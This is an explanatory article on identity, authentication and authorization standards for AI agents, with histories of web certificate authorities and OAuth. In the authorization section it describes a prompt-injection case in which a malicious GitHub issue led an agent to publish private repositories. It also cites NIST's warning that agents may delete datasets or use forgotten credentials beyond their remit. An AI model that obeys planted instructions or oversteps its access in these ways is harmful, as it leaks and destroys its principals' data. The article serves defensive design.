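# Identity and authentication standards for AI agents, and how early choices could become permanent

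## What a credential for an AI agent has to prove

Identity and authentication standards for AI agents are shared technical rules for how an agent shows what it is, and on whose authority it acts, when it contacts a website, an online service or another program. An AI agent here means software that repeatedly calls an AI model and acts through tools or services until a task ends. Agents now read company files, publish code, buy things and pass work to other agents, but most of the services they contact built their login systems for people or conventional programs. Organizations working on this mismatch include the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic protocols; the OpenID Foundation, an industry group that maintains login standards; and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

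The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The relying party is the website, service or other agent that decides whether to accept what the agent presents. An identifier is a name for an agent and proves nothing by itself. A credential is data that lets the relying party check a claim about the agent, such as its identifier or its permissions.

### A trip, a sub-agent and an airline

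Suppose an employee, Ana, asks her company's AI agent to book a trip to a conference in Lisbon for at most $1,200. The agent finds a flight and hires another company's sub-agent that specialises in buying tickets. The sub-agent contacts an airline, chooses a $640 fare and pays with the employer's card. The airline has never dealt with either agent. It receives only a request for a seat with some data attached, and it has to decide from that data whether to issue the ticket.

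The airline might want to know five things:

- Which software is this? The airline may have had trouble with an earlier release of the same product.
- Which running copy is it? The operator may have thousands of copies at work at once, and only one of them may be misbehaving.
- Who is responsible? If the payment bounces, the airline needs a person or a company to pursue.
- What did that person or company permit? Ana set a limit of $1,200 for the whole trip, and she did not ask for business class.
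- Does the permission still stand? Ana may have cancelled the trip, or left the company this morning.

Standards writers have not always kept these apart. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a discussion at a recent IETF meeting about OAuth, the web's usual method for giving a program limited access to an account. OAuth gives each program an identifier, but the people who work on it have often been vague about whether that identifier names a piece of software or one running instance of it. The difference matters to the airline because blocking the software would turn away every customer who uses it.

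*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the agent someone configures by giving a model instructions and tools, the process running on a particular machine, and the authority a person or organisation has delegated. A credential for one of these proves little about the others. For example, proof that a trusted process sent a request doesn't show whether somebody has slipped new instructions into the text the agent reads.

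The airline will not always need all five answers. For a cheap, fully paid ticket, it may care about little beyond the payment. Flanagan suggests that how much a service asks should depend on the purpose, and gives liability as perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent at all. When an agent overspends, someone has to work out which parties took part and what authority each had.

### Keys, certificates and tokens

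Most of the available answers use public-key signatures. The sub-agent's operator generates two linked numbers: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it can share with anyone. Software with the private key can compute a signature over a message, such as an order for one seat at $640. The public key can be used to check the signature but not to produce one. If somebody changes $640 to $6,400 on the way, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows the airline that the holder of the matching private key signed exactly this order, but not who the holder is.

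A certificate supplies the name. It is a statement linking a public key to a name, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. The airline keeps a trust list of the authorities whose statements it accepts without further proof. If the sub-agent's certificate comes from an authority on the list, the airline can link the key to a named company. How confident it can be in that link depends on how carefully the authority checked that the key belonged to the company.

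Signing every request takes effort, so many services instead use a bearer token, a string of characters that works for anyone who has a copy. If Ana's agent carries a bearer token for the company's travel account and the token ends up in a log file, anyone who reads the log can book trips too. The usual remedy is proof of possession, which ties the token to a public key and requires the sender to show with each request that it controls the matching private key. A copied token is then useless on its own. OAuth's version is called DPoP, for Demonstrating Proof of Possession.

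Proving possession of a signing key is less secure when an agent shares a machine with a lot of other software, as agents often do. A thief who gets a program onto that machine may not need to copy the key if the program can ask for signatures. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) tries to address this with a design, not yet fully built, that keeps keys in secure hardware behind a separate program, which signs only for processes it launched itself. Ganesan concedes that this check is weaker on computers that cannot reliably establish which process started which, and adds human approval for high-risk actions.

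Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. If Ana calls off the trip, the airline has to find out, either by asking the issuer or by receiving a notice, and until then the old credential still works. Short expiry times reduce how long a cancelled credential can be used, but they work less well for agents than for people because software can do a lot in five minutes. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, proposes also capping the number of operations. A credential that allows only one purchase limits the loss even if notice of the cancellation arrives late.

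Attestation is signed evidence about the hardware or software that is running. Typically, hardware in the sub-agent's server measures the software as it loads and signs the result, and a verifier compares that measurement with the expected one. This could show the airline that the sub-agent runs the release its operator says it runs, or that its private key is held in a chip and cannot be exported. Otsuka and colleagues point out that verifying an agent's hardware or software cannot guarantee its behavior, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input.

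### Why authentication does not settle authorization

Authentication means checking who or what is making a request, and authorization means deciding what that party may do. Suppose the sub-agent signs its order, its certificate is valid, and attestation confirms its software. The airline then knows which sub-agent sent the order and what software it runs, but it doesn't know about the $1,200 limit or whether Ana asked for a trip at all.

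Ganesan describes a 2025 incident in which an agent with a genuine credential had too much access. Someone posted a malicious issue, a kind of public bug report, on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent read it, then opened its user's private code repositories and published their contents. The attacker did not have to steal or forge a credential, because the agent's own token covered every repository the user could reach. Limiting the token to the public repository where the issue was posted would have protected the private ones, whereas a stronger login would have made no difference.

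Proof of authority also need not reveal who granted it, as Flanagan points out. An airline could accept a signed voucher for one seat at up to $700, from an issuer on its trust list, without learning Ana's name. This matters because reliable identifiers for agents could also let services track the people behind them.

Even a perfect authorization check would let Ana's agent buy a $640 ticket for the wrong day, because the purchase is within what she permitted. Permissions can limit an agent's mistakes, and a good record can show afterwards who made them, but neither prevents the agent from misreading the conference dates.

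### Delegation and impersonation

Ana's agent could get into her airline account in two ways. She could give it her password, and it would log in as her. This is impersonation, and the airline cannot tell the agent from its principal, Ana. Or the airline could issue the agent its own credential, which records that Ana has given it limited authority. This is delegation, and it lets the airline tell the two apart.

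South explains that the delegated version is a token containing two identities. One field names the user who granted the authority, and another names the agent using it. In a common token format, these fields are called "sub" (subject) and "act" (actor).

The difference matters when something goes wrong, such as the agent getting stuck in a loop and booking forty seats. Under impersonation, the airline's log lists forty purchases by Ana, who cannot show that she didn't make them. To stop the bookings, the airline has to freeze her account or make her change her password, which locks out Ana along with the agent. Under delegation, each entry names both Ana and the agent, and the airline can cancel the agent's credential while Ana keeps using her account.

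The airline deals only with the sub-agent, but it needs to check the whole chain of authorization from the sub-agent through Ana's agent to Ana. Permissions should also shrink at every step. Ana allowed her agent to spend $1,200 on a trip, but the sub-agent only needs permission to buy one flight for $640.

South describes two ways for Ana's agent to give a sub-agent narrower permissions. It can ask a central server to issue a narrower token, which makes permissions easier to cancel later but adds a delay at each step. Alternatively, some token formats let the agent narrow its own token and pass on the result without contacting anyone. This is quick and works between organisations that share no server, but if Ana then withdraws her permission, there is no clear way to extend the withdrawal to every narrowed copy already in circulation. In October 2025 South called revocation in these delegation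 chains largely unsolved, and in April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues still found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of more than one step.

Some agents instead operate a web browser, clicking through the airline's pages as Ana would, and never request a delegated token. South considers it nearly impossible to distinguish such an agent's actions from the user's.

### How agents get access today

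Current practice is far from the delegated version. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post drawing on public comments and talks with people in the industry, describes several habits that security specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate.

The first is sharing passwords. People give an agent their personal or work logins because that is the fastest way to get it working. This is the plainest form of impersonation, and NIST objects to the loss of accountability, especially in financial transactions and health records, where it matters that nobody can later deny having done something.

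Developers often give agents long-lived API keys. An API is the interface through which one program uses another, and an API key is a fixed string that grants access to it. Like a bearer token, the key works for whoever has it, and it commonly grants access to everything the service offers. NIST finds such keys unprotected in configuration files, text documents and logs. Agents increase the exposure because they carry their keys across many networks and tools. An agent that exists for only ten minutes may also hold a key that works for years.

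Broad permissions are also an old problem, and replacing API keys with a modern system does not solve it by itself, since an administrator can grant too much access in any format. NIST expects agents to make the consequences worse. A person mostly leaves excess access unused, but an agent with a loosely worded goal may quickly try many ways to reach it, and may delete an entire dataset or use a forgotten credential to get further into the system.

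Some agents run on a person's own computer under that person's user account. Developers like this because it is convenient, but it combines the faults already described because the agent acts as the user, has all the user's access, and often uses keys stored in local files. NIST recommends confining such agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can run commands without reaching the rest of the machine.

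NIST warns against relying too heavily on asking a person to approve each step as a safeguard, because people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. Ana's approval of the $640 fare would then be on record, but it would be little evidence that she had considered the purchase.

NIST advises giving every agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it, and using short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens. It says existing standards already allow much of this inside a company. This is harder for consumer services, which have little control over the agents that connect and may not recognise them as agents. The airline is in much the same position, and NIST has postponed work on such cases. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the draft plan behind the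 project, limits the first round of work to agents within an enterprise and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources.

The most recent figures on how common these bad habits are come from a survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives by Postman, which sells tools for working with APIs and so has an interest in the subject. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the results on 20 November. About four in ten respondents had not worked out how credentials and identity should work for agents. Three in ten let agents log in with the same credentials as any other program, about a third gave each agent its own identity, and only 9% had a process for retiring an agent. Some of this may be less alarming than it sounds, since just a quarter of the organisations had agents calling their APIs in production and the rest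 may not have needed an answer yet. But experience did not seem to stop companies from letting agents share ordinary credentials. Companies that described themselves as designing their APIs first were better at keeping lists of their agents and naming an owner for each, yet 43.2% of them allowed this sharing, compared with 23.0% of companies that did not work that way at all.

Data that the security company Nudge Security gathered from its customers' systems shows how the sharing comes about. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) describes employees who build agents inside sales software or project trackers. Some of these products give an agent its own account, but often the agent uses its creator's access, and the logs then attribute its actions to the employee. The agent may keep that access after the employee moves to another job, so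 people inside the company also fail to ask the airline's fifth question, whether the permission still stands.

### Lock-in and the two questions

Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep a standard in use even though its users would prefer another. It can begin early, because each airline, agent maker and login service that builds for one format is another party that would have to switch along with the others.

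There are two questions to ask of any credential scheme for AI agents: whether it lets people trace an agent's act to someone responsible and stop the agent, and which of its early choices would be hard to reverse once others have built on them. Web certificates and OAuth have been in use long enough to provide evidence on both. Most schemes for agents are still drafts that change within months, so their designers can still fix a bad choice easily.

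## Web certificate authorities: how trust was granted, abused and withdrawn

Web certificates let a browser check that it has reached the site named in its address bar. Browsers have relied on them since the 1990s. In that time, several certificate authorities have failed badly, and browser makers have found out how hard it is to remove one.

### How a browser checks a certificate

When someone opens a bank's website, the bank's server sends the browser a certificate for the bank's domain name and proves that it holds the matching private key. A certificate authority signed that certificate with the key of an intermediate certificate, and signed the intermediate with the key of a root certificate. The browser follows this chain of signatures up to the root and accepts it only if the root is on its trust list, which comes with the browser or the operating system. It also checks that every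 signature is correct and that no certificate has expired, and it is supposed to check that none has been revoked.

Before signing a certificate, the authority usually checks that the applicant controls the domain. It gives the applicant some data to post at an address on the site, then looks for it there. For some certificates, authorities also investigate the company applying, but an ordinary certificate is not evidence of who runs the site.

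Any authority could issue a certificate for any domain (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015, *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*). This was the weak point, because a bank that chose its own authority carefully was still exposed to mistakes at all the others. The certificate format has an optional field that restricts an authority to certain names, but authorities seldom used it and few browsers supported it. Liu and colleagues took a trust list of 222 roots from Apple's desktop operating system and found 1,946 intermediate certificates underneath them.

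### The DigiNotar breach

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. It issued certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and Dutch government services. In 2011 an intruder broke into its systems. According to *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report by the security company Fox-IT, the intruder entered through DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June, reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July, and produced the first false certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 false certificates and warned that the list was incomplete. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), lists the names on the certificates, including Google, Facebook, Skype, Twitter, the anonymity network Tor and the CIA.

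The issuing servers were in a physically secure room, but they all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator password gave access to all of them, and Prins found that password weak. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a separate hardware module, but staff had left at least some of the keys active, so the intruder could request signatures from the compromised servers without copying the keys. Ganesan's design for agents tries to prevent the same kind of misuse.

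DigiNotar noticed the false certificates on 19 July, when its staff repaired a routine test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records. It revoked those it could find but missed at least one, which was valid for every address ending in google.com. It hired a security firm but didn't tell the browser makers.

From 4 August somebody used that certificate to spy on people in Iran. The attacker most likely planted false entries in the servers that translate domain names into network addresses, so people who typed a Google address reached the attacker's machine. Most browsers gave no warning, because the certificate traced back to a root on their trust lists. The attacker could collect passwords and read mail in transit. Prins adds that a stolen login cookie would also have given the attacker access to a victim's stored mail, and that an attacker who receives someone's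 mail can reset that person's passwords on other services.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 internet addresses that had encountered the false certificate, 95% of them in Iran. A sample of the rest were mostly proxies and anonymity services. The researchers call the count a very rough guide to how many people encountered the certificate, since several people can share an address and one person can use several.

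The attack came to light on 28 August because a Gmail user posted a warning from the Chrome browser on a Google support forum. Google had built into Chrome a short list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's own sites, a technique called pinning, and DigiNotar was not on it. Tehran Bureau's *Internet Security Attacks on Iran Google Users Went Undetected for 2 Months* (2011) put the exposure at nearly two months, which is roughly the time since the intruder made the certificate. Judging by the request logs, mass interception lasted about three and a half weeks. Few other companies could have protected themselves this way, because few make a browser. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said at the time that hard-coding such lists does not scale.

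### Why browsers had to ship updates

DigiNotar revoked the Google certificate on 29 August, but it couldn't revoke certificates it didn't know about. The intruder had tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar kept on the same servers that issued the certificates. Browsers could check whether a certificate was still valid by querying a DigiNotar server, which normally answered "good" for any serial number missing from its records. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed that answer to "revoked". An attacker who controlled a victim's connection could still block the browser's query.

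The remaining option was to remove DigiNotar from the trust list, which required a new version of each browser. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for making the removal permanent. DigiNotar had kept quiet about the false certificates for six weeks, even though some were for Mozilla's own add-ons site; nobody knew how many more existed; and attackers were already using them. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first exempted the certificates DigiNotar issued for government services. It withdrew the exemption within days, after the government audited DigiNotar and took back its assurance that those certificates were safe.

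Removing DigiNotar's root certificate was not enough. Mozilla (2011) explained in a security advisory of 6 September that Firefox might still accept a DigiNotar certificate if another authority had also signed for it, so a further update marked DigiNotar's certificates as explicitly distrusted. Anyone who did not install the updates remained exposed. Readers commenting on Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) complained that US export rules kept people in Iran from downloading or updating Chrome.

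A Dutch court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. The company was small, but the Dutch state could not stop using its certificates overnight. Hoogstraaten and colleagues record that DigiNotar's government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, more than three weeks after the state publicly withdrew its trust. In November the tax administration still depended on some DigiNotar certificates, having taken extra security measures and accepted the remaining risk.

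### Certificate Transparency

Google learned of the false certificate only because one victim used Chrome and reported the warning. Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers developed in the following years, makes such certificates visible by having authorities publish what they issue. Chrome has required it for all new certificates since 2018. It works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a near-final version to several public logs run by different organisations.
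2. Each log returns a signed timestamp. This commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a fixed time, typically a day.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the finished certificate. The browser rejects a certificate that lacks enough timestamps from logs it recognises.
4. Programs called monitors download the new entries and search them for particular names. A bank that runs a monitor, or pays for one, can find any certificate for its domain that it did not request.

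The logs are append-only, so an operator cannot change or delete an old entry without being detectable. The log's software computes a short fingerprint of each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until a single value summarises the whole log. The operator signs that value at intervals. Anyone with two of the signed values can request a short proof that the later log contains everything in the earlier one. A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different people, which is a reason for browsers to ask for timestamps from more than one log and for monitors to compare the logs they receive.

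Under these rules, Chrome would have rejected the Google certificate unless the intruder at DigiNotar had logged it. Logging it would have let Google spot it by about 11 July, more than three weeks before the interception began.

However, logs also accept false certificates, and a false certificate works until somebody notices it and gets it blocked. The owner of a small site that nobody monitors may never notice. A domain owner can also publish a record naming the only authorities that may issue certificates for the domain. This helps against careless authorities, but an intruder who controls an authority's servers can ignore it.

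### How Symantec and Entrust lost browser trust

Browser makers removed DigiNotar within days, but they could not do that to Symantec. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) lists Thawte, VeriSign, GeoTrust and RapidSSL among Symantec's brands, and those four accounted for about 31% of the valid certificates that Liu and colleagues had collected by 2015. Google accused Symantec of issuing certificates without proper checks. Google put the number at 30,000 and Symantec put it at 127, according to Terms.Law's *Google Will Reject Symantec's SSL Certificates* (2017).

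Google first proposed to act in August 2017, but after a long public argument it settled for a slower schedule, which it published on 11 September in *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Chrome 66, planned for general release on 17 April 2018, would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016. Google had required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from that month, so the older ones were the hardest for outsiders to examine. Chrome 70 would reject the rest, and eWeek's *Google Sets Deadline to Replace Symantec Website Certificates* dated that release to 13 September 2018. Site owners had about seven months to replace the older certificates and a year to replace the others. Symantec meanwhile agreed to sell the business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a 30% stake.

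On 27 June 2024, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust. A passage reproduced in the blog post *Chrome's Entrust Certificate Distrust* attributes the decision to six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments to improve. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Entrust's chief executive, Wilkinson (2024), called the decision disappointing but wrote that the company understood what had led to it.

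Google moved the cut-off from 1 to 12 November, which made the notice period four and a half months. No working website broke on that date, because Chrome continued to accept any Entrust certificate with a log timestamp from before the cut-off until the certificate expired. Google pointed out that site owners could delay the switch by getting a new Entrust certificate shortly before the cut-off.

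A log timestamp is a more reliable basis for a cutoff than the date inside a certificate, which a dishonest authority can backdate. An authority's size also protects it less, because a browser maker can reject its new certificates without breaking the sites that already depend on it. A cutoff would not have helped much against DigiNotar's intruder, whose certificates already existed.

It is hard to say how much Symantec's size protected it. Comodo, another large authority, also issued false certificates after a break-in in March 2011, and Fox-IT found the same intruder's signature at DigiNotar. Comodo stayed on the trust lists. Some readers of Mozilla's post suspected that it was too big to fail, while Mozilla said that Comodo had contained the breach and reported it immediately. With Symantec, Google openly gave sites time to move. Waiting was also less dangerous, because nobody was known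 to be using Symantec's certificates for anything like the interception in Iran.

Browser makers made all these decisions themselves. One reader told Mozilla that it was acting as judge, jury and executioner. Veditz replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. This is a fair answer to users, but a site owner can't choose its visitors' browsers, and an authority can hardly sell certificates that a major browser rejects. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.6* (2025) states that Google includes or removes authorities "at its sole discretion".

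Google has also made removal more routine. Its *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (5 February 2026) phases out roots whose keys are more than 15 years old and, from September 2027, allows each authority only two roots. An authority that wants to stay on the list has to keep applying with new roots.

### Why revocation failed

Removing an authority is a remedy for rare, serious failures. When a thief steals one site's private key, the owner is supposed to have the certificate revoked, and browsers are supposed to find out, for which there were two main methods. A revocation list is a signed file of the serial numbers an authority has cancelled, which the browser downloads. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser requests the status of a single certificate from the authority and gets a signed answer. Lists can be large, while OCSP adds a delay and reveals to the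 authority which sites a person visits.

Neither method works if the authority's server does not respond. The security blog ImperialViolet (2011) explained that browsers had historically connected anyway, since one authority's outage could otherwise take down large parts of the web. But an attacker on the victim's network can often block the request too, so the check fails when it is needed. Liu and colleagues argued that browsers should refuse the connection if they get no response.

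In a partial fix called stapling, the website fetches a recent OCSP answer and sends it with its certificate. This removes most of the delay and keeps the visit private from the certificate authority. But an attacker with a stolen key can leave the answer out, and a browser that accepts missing answers will still connect.

Liu and colleagues measured how site owners, certificate authorities and browsers each handled revocation. To study site owners, they used 74 internet scans made between October 2013 and March 2015, which contained 5.07 million certificates that had been valid at some point. They then downloaded 2,800 revocation lists every day for six months. More than 8% of unexpired certificates had been revoked. Most of these revocations followed the 2014 disclosure of Heartbleed, a bug that let attackers read private keys from a server's memory. Before the disclosure, the share was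 just over 1%. Yet earlier research they cite found that a month after the disclosure, only about 13% of the site owners who should have revoked their certificates had done so.

The authorities' lists of revoked certificates were often too big to fetch while a page loads. The typical certificate pointed to a list of 51 kilobytes, and the largest list was 76 megabytes. An OCSP exchange usually took less than one kilobyte. With stapling, browsers would not have had to request either the list or the OCSP response, but only about 3% of certificates came from servers that consistently supported it.

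To test how browsers check for revoked certificates, the researchers created their own root certificate, installed it on test machines and generated 244 set-ups, varying the length of the certificate chain, the revocation method and the kind of failure. They tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No browser in its default settings checked the revocation status of every certificate and refused to connect when it could not get that status. Internet Explorer did the most checks, and no mobile browser checked for revocation at all.

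For most certificates, Chrome relied on CRLSet, a list of revoked certificates that Google compiles and sends to Chrome users. Google capped the file at 250 kilobytes, and it contained 41,105 of the 11.46 million revocations the researchers found, or 0.35%. This figure probably overstates the danger, because Google deliberately left out revocations made for administrative reasons, and a single Apple list held 2.6 million of the total. Coverage was higher but still poor for the thousand most popular websites, where CRLSet included 41 of 392 revoked certificates, or about 10%.

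Liu and colleagues write that browsers rarely checked whether certificates had been revoked, so site owners saw little point in revoking them, and the resulting scarcity of revocations gave browser makers little reason to check. They suggested compressing the list of revoked certificates so it could hold far more. Mozilla later developed a related method, CRLite, and began using it in desktop Firefox in 2025.

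### Shorter lifetimes instead

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority that issues free certificates to a large share of the web, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025, citing privacy as a main reason. It still publishes revocation lists, which browser makers now collect and condense for their users. Whether a revoked certificate stops working therefore depends largely on the browser maker.

Certificates that expire sooner depend less on revocation. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a web certificate. The limit fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and it will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

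Let's Encrypt is shortening certificate lifetimes faster. It introduced 45-day certificates for early adopters in 2026, according to its *Upcoming Let’s Encrypt Profile Changes On May 13*. Certificates lasting 160 hours, a little under a week, have been generally available since 15 January, according to webhosting.today's *Let's Encrypt Changes Its Root Certificates on May 13* (2026). Let's Encrypt's *Upcoming Features* explains that these are so short-lived that they need no revocation information.

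The false Google certificate was 50 days old when DigiNotar revoked it, so a 47-day limit on certificate lifetimes would have ended the interception only three days earlier. A 160-hour limit could have prevented the interception, if the intruder had been unable to give the certificate a later starting date. Fox-IT found no trace of the intruder on DigiNotar's network after 24 July, and a certificate issued that day would have expired by the end of the month, before the interception began.

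Short certificate lifetimes mean more frequent renewals and make sites more dependent on their authority. With a 47-day limit, anyone who renews certificates by hand has to do it about eight times a year, and Google will require authorities to support automatic renewal from March 2027. If an authority stops issuing for several days, sites with 160-hour certificates start to fail. Browser makers avoided a similar outage by tolerating missing OCSP responses. The IETF draft that treats agents as ordinary software also relies on short-lived credentials, but an agent that is buying forty plane seats has to be stopped within minutes.

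### Chrome's rule on client certificates

So far only the website has shown a certificate. TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, also lets the connecting program, or client, show one. Each certificate lists its permitted uses, and Let's Encrypt's certificates used to allow use by both websites and clients. In principle, the company behind Ana's ticket-buying sub-agent could have used its free website certificate to log in to the airline, and the airline could have checked it against the same trust list that browsers use.

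Google is closing this route by requiring new website certificates to be for servers only. Version 1.6 of its policy set the start date at 15 June 2026. Version 1.8 kept that date for new intermediate certificates but moved it to 15 March 2027 for website certificates. Guides written before the change, such as one from Encryption Consulting, still give the old date. If an authority breaks the rule, Chrome will stop trusting new certificates from the whole hierarchy concerned 90 days after Google detects the violation.

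Some authorities have already stopped issuing certificates for TLS client authentication. In *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025), Let's Encrypt attributes its decision to Google's requirements. Its last date for issuing these certificates was 8 July 2026. DigiCert will continue to offer them until 1 March 2027.

Client certificates are still allowed, and Google's policy does not apply to private authorities. But Ristić points out in *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* that a root on Chrome's list can no longer serve any other purpose anywhere. The rule therefore affects software that has nothing to do with Chrome. According to webhosting.today, the systems most at risk include company servers that log in to one another and chat servers that exchange messages.

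Companies whose agents only contact their own systems can run a private authority, as Let's Encrypt recommends for many uses. This is harder for the airline, which would have to decide whether to accept the private authority of each company whose agents might call, or find a shared one. DigiCert (2025) reports that Chrome's team mentioned one candidate, a separate certificate system called X9, at an industry meeting. DigiCert sells X9 certificates, so it has a financial interest in the idea.

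A public web certificate would have shown the airline little more than which domain the sub-agent's operator controls, but the airline does lose a trust list that somebody else maintains. Google and Mozilla could drop a bad authority for everyone because they made the software that checked the certificates. When an agent logs in, the airline's own server checks the agent's certificate, so each airline would have to drop a bad authority itself unless they all agreed to follow the same list.

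## OAuth 2.0: lending access with tokens

With OAuth, the service that holds an account also issues the credentials for it. An app that wants to read someone's airline receipts gets a token from the airline, so the airline only has to recognise its own tokens and doesn't need a list of outside authorities to trust. The IETF published the current version, OAuth 2.0, in October 2012.

### How an app gets a token

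Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, the draft of the next version, define four roles. Suppose Ana wants an expenses app to collect receipts from her airline account. Ana is the resource owner and the app is the client. The airline runs the other two: a resource server, which stores the receipts, and an authorization server, which logs people in and issues tokens. The usual exchange is the authorization code flow:

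1. Ana clicks a button in the app, which sends her browser to the authorization server with the app's identifier, the access it wants and an address to return to.
2. Ana logs in to the airline and sees a page that names the app and describes the access. She approves it.
3. The authorization server sends her browser back to the app with an authorization code, a temporary credential.
4. The app sends the code directly to the authorization server, and proves which app it is if it has a secret for that purpose.
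5. The authorization server returns an access token and often a refresh token.
6. The app presents the access token to the resource server, which checks it and returns the receipts.

The code may look like a detour, but it keeps the token out of Ana's browser, where other software could read it.

The access Ana approves is called a scope, such as "read receipts". OAuth lets each service define its own scopes, so if the airline offers only "full account access", Ana has to grant that or do without the app. The access token usually expires soon. The app then sends the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token without asking Ana again. A refresh token can stay valid for months, so it is more useful to a thief than an access token.

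Before OAuth, Ana would have typed her airline password into the app so that it could impersonate her. Hardt and colleagues point out that the app also had to store the password, typically in readable form, and that she could cut off one app only by changing the password, which cut off every other app she had given it to. With OAuth, she can cancel one app's access without affecting the others. The airline can also change how it logs people in without asking app makers to change anything.

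### From signed requests to bearer tokens

OAuth 1.0, which the IETF published in April 2010, had the app sign each request. The app used two secrets, one of its own and one that came with the token, to compute a signature over the request's address and parameters, the time, and a number it would use only once. The request did not include the secrets, so an eavesdropper who copied it could not sign a new one. But the app and the server had to sort and encode the parameters in exactly the same way. If they encoded a single character differently, the server rejected the request.

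OAuth 2.0 allowed bearer tokens instead. The app adds the token to its request and relies on the encrypted connection to keep it secret. In October 2010 David Recordon of Facebook wrote that generating signatures had been too difficult for developers. Laurie (2010), who worked at Google, disagreed and blamed OAuth's promoters for not supplying software libraries that did the tricky part. He thought OAuth was unique among security protocols "in expecting everyone to bake it themselves".

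In September 2010, Eran Hammer, then the editor of the OAuth 2.0 specification, argued for signatures on the working group's mailing list. He warned that app developers often ignore errors about invalid certificates, which leaves the encrypted connection open to interception. Encryption also tends to end at the entrance to a company's network, and insiders can read the tokens beyond that point. An app that sends a bearer token to the wrong server also gives that server a working credential.

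Yaron Goland of Microsoft replied in *OAuth 2.0 Bearer tokens* that a well-designed token is short-lived and names the service it is for, so a server that receives one by mistake cannot use it elsewhere. He also argued that OAuth 1.0's signatures protected less than people assumed. They did not cover the server's response, and they covered the body of a request only if it was a web form. Storing every single-use number was impractical for large services, so an attacker could send the same request again.

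Goland was right that the old signatures had gaps, but in defending bearer tokens he assumed a careful designer, and the finished standard did not require tokens to expire.

### Hammer's resignation

Hammer resigned as editor in June 2012, after three years and more than two dozen drafts, and took his name off the specification. In *OAuth 2.0 and the Road to Hell* (Hammer, 2012), he objected that tokens were no longer tied to a particular app, since apps didn't have to present their own credentials with each request. He also complained that the group had settled disagreements by leaving choices open, including the type of token and how an app authenticates itself, so that "pretty much anything can be called OAuth 2.0 compliant". He thought a security expert could build a safe service from the specification, but most developers would not. Tschofenig (2012), in *Oauth blog post*, saw nothing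 unusual in an editor stepping down after the group rejected some of his design decisions, in particular one about security.

youngju.dev (2026), a developer's blog, calls OAuth 2.0 the de facto standard for virtually all authorization between programs. The usual reply to Hammer is therefore that the simpler design won. It is hard to say how much simplicity contributed, because by 2012 many apps that wanted data from Google had to use OAuth 2.0 regardless. Hammer expected it to spread for lack of alternatives.

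He also predicted that OAuth 2.0 would have major security failures within a couple of years, and that it would become "another hated protocol you are stuck with". He already had an example of being stuck in Facebook, which had in effect committed itself before the standard was finished. It was running a draft about a year and a half old and had no reason to update, because an app written for Facebook's version was unlikely to work with any other provider.

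Hammer hoped for a short, simple version that would suit most websites. The IETF has instead added to the standard piece by piece. *Mapping the Future of OAuth*, by Bonfim, Santos and Braga, surveys the additions the working group has adopted as drafts and identifies security improvements as a main trend.

### Removing the unsafe options

OAuth 2.0 offered several ways to get a token, some less secure than others. The implicit grant, meant for apps that run entirely inside a browser, skipped the code and put the access token directly in the address the browser returned to. Tokens then leaked through browser histories and scripts on the page. Another option let the app collect the user's password and exchange it for a token, which brought back the password sharing OAuth was supposed to end.

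Even the code could leak, for example to a malicious app on the same phone. In 2015 the IETF published a remedy called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The app generates a random secret for each login and sends only a fingerprint of it in step 1. In step 4 it has to send the secret itself, which someone who intercepted only the code does not have.

In January 2025 the IETF collected such lessons in RFC 9700, *OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues. It advises against the implicit grant and forbids the password option. It also requires authorization servers to compare return addresses exactly, because loose comparison had let attackers divert codes and tokens to their own servers. By July 2026 the working group had drafted further corrections in *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026).

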